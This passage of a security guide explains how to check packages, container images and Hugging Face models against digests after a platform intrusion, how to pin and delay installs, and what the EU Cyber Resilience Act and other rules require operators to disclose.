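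A list of the artifacts in use should include packages, container images, models and datasets, with the exact version and last download date of each. Lock files and deployment files list many of these artifacts. Models are easier to miss because a program may download them when it starts.

A program that loads the `main` branch may fetch a newer version, so the user should copy the local cache to another disk before running anything. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's Python library from contacting the hub.

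**Compare them with what the platform serves now.** The user downloads the current files into a separate folder, computes their digests without loading them, and does the same for the old copies. For a model cached on July 6, the result might be:

| Commit on `main` | Digest of the weights | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The model has not changed since July 6 |
| Different | Same | Somebody changed another file or the history, so the user should see what else differs |
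| Different | Different | A new version, which the owner should confirm |
| Same | Different | A damaged copy or a serious problem, since one commit should always give the same weights |

In the last case, the user should download the file again on another machine, keep every copy and tell the platform. If an altered file may have run on a machine, the user also has to treat that machine's passwords and keys as stolen.

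Companies often download packages and images through their own proxy, as OpenAI did. The proxy may have stored a bad file even if the original registry is clean, so the comparison has to include the files the proxy serves.

To pin good versions, an image request should contain the image's digest, a package list should contain the digest of each file, and a model request should contain a commit identifier. Ideally, all of these come from before the exposure window, because pinning what the platform serves on the day of the announcement could lock in the intruder's version.

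PyPI took down both malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so waiting even one day before installing new releases would have protected users who installed packages directly from PyPI. The package manager pnpm has a setting for the minimum age of a release, and uv, a Python installer, can ignore files uploaded after a chosen date. A delay also holds back security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. It works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, which is much less likely for an obscure model than for a popular package.

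### What operators have to disclose

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's main law for software products. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, so they didn't apply to that intrusion. Manufacturers that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU must now report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. An intrusion that could put malicious code into a published package would count as severe.

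| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the problem | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification |
| One month after that notification for an incident, or 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw | A final report |

These reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

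A hub's position is less clear. According to the act's introductory text, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. A hub wouldn't normally have to report a tampered model just because a user had uploaded it, but it might have to report a compromise of software that it supplies commercially. The March attack on LiteLLM came before the reporting duties began, but the second attack, on October 21, 2026, came after. BerriAI may have had to report that one if it supplies LiteLLM commercially in the EU.

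EU data protection law usually requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Companies listed on US stock exchanges generally must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

None of these rules requires an operator to publish the digests it compared, where it kept the reference, or who repeated the check. Users get those details only if the operator volunteers them or a contract requires them.
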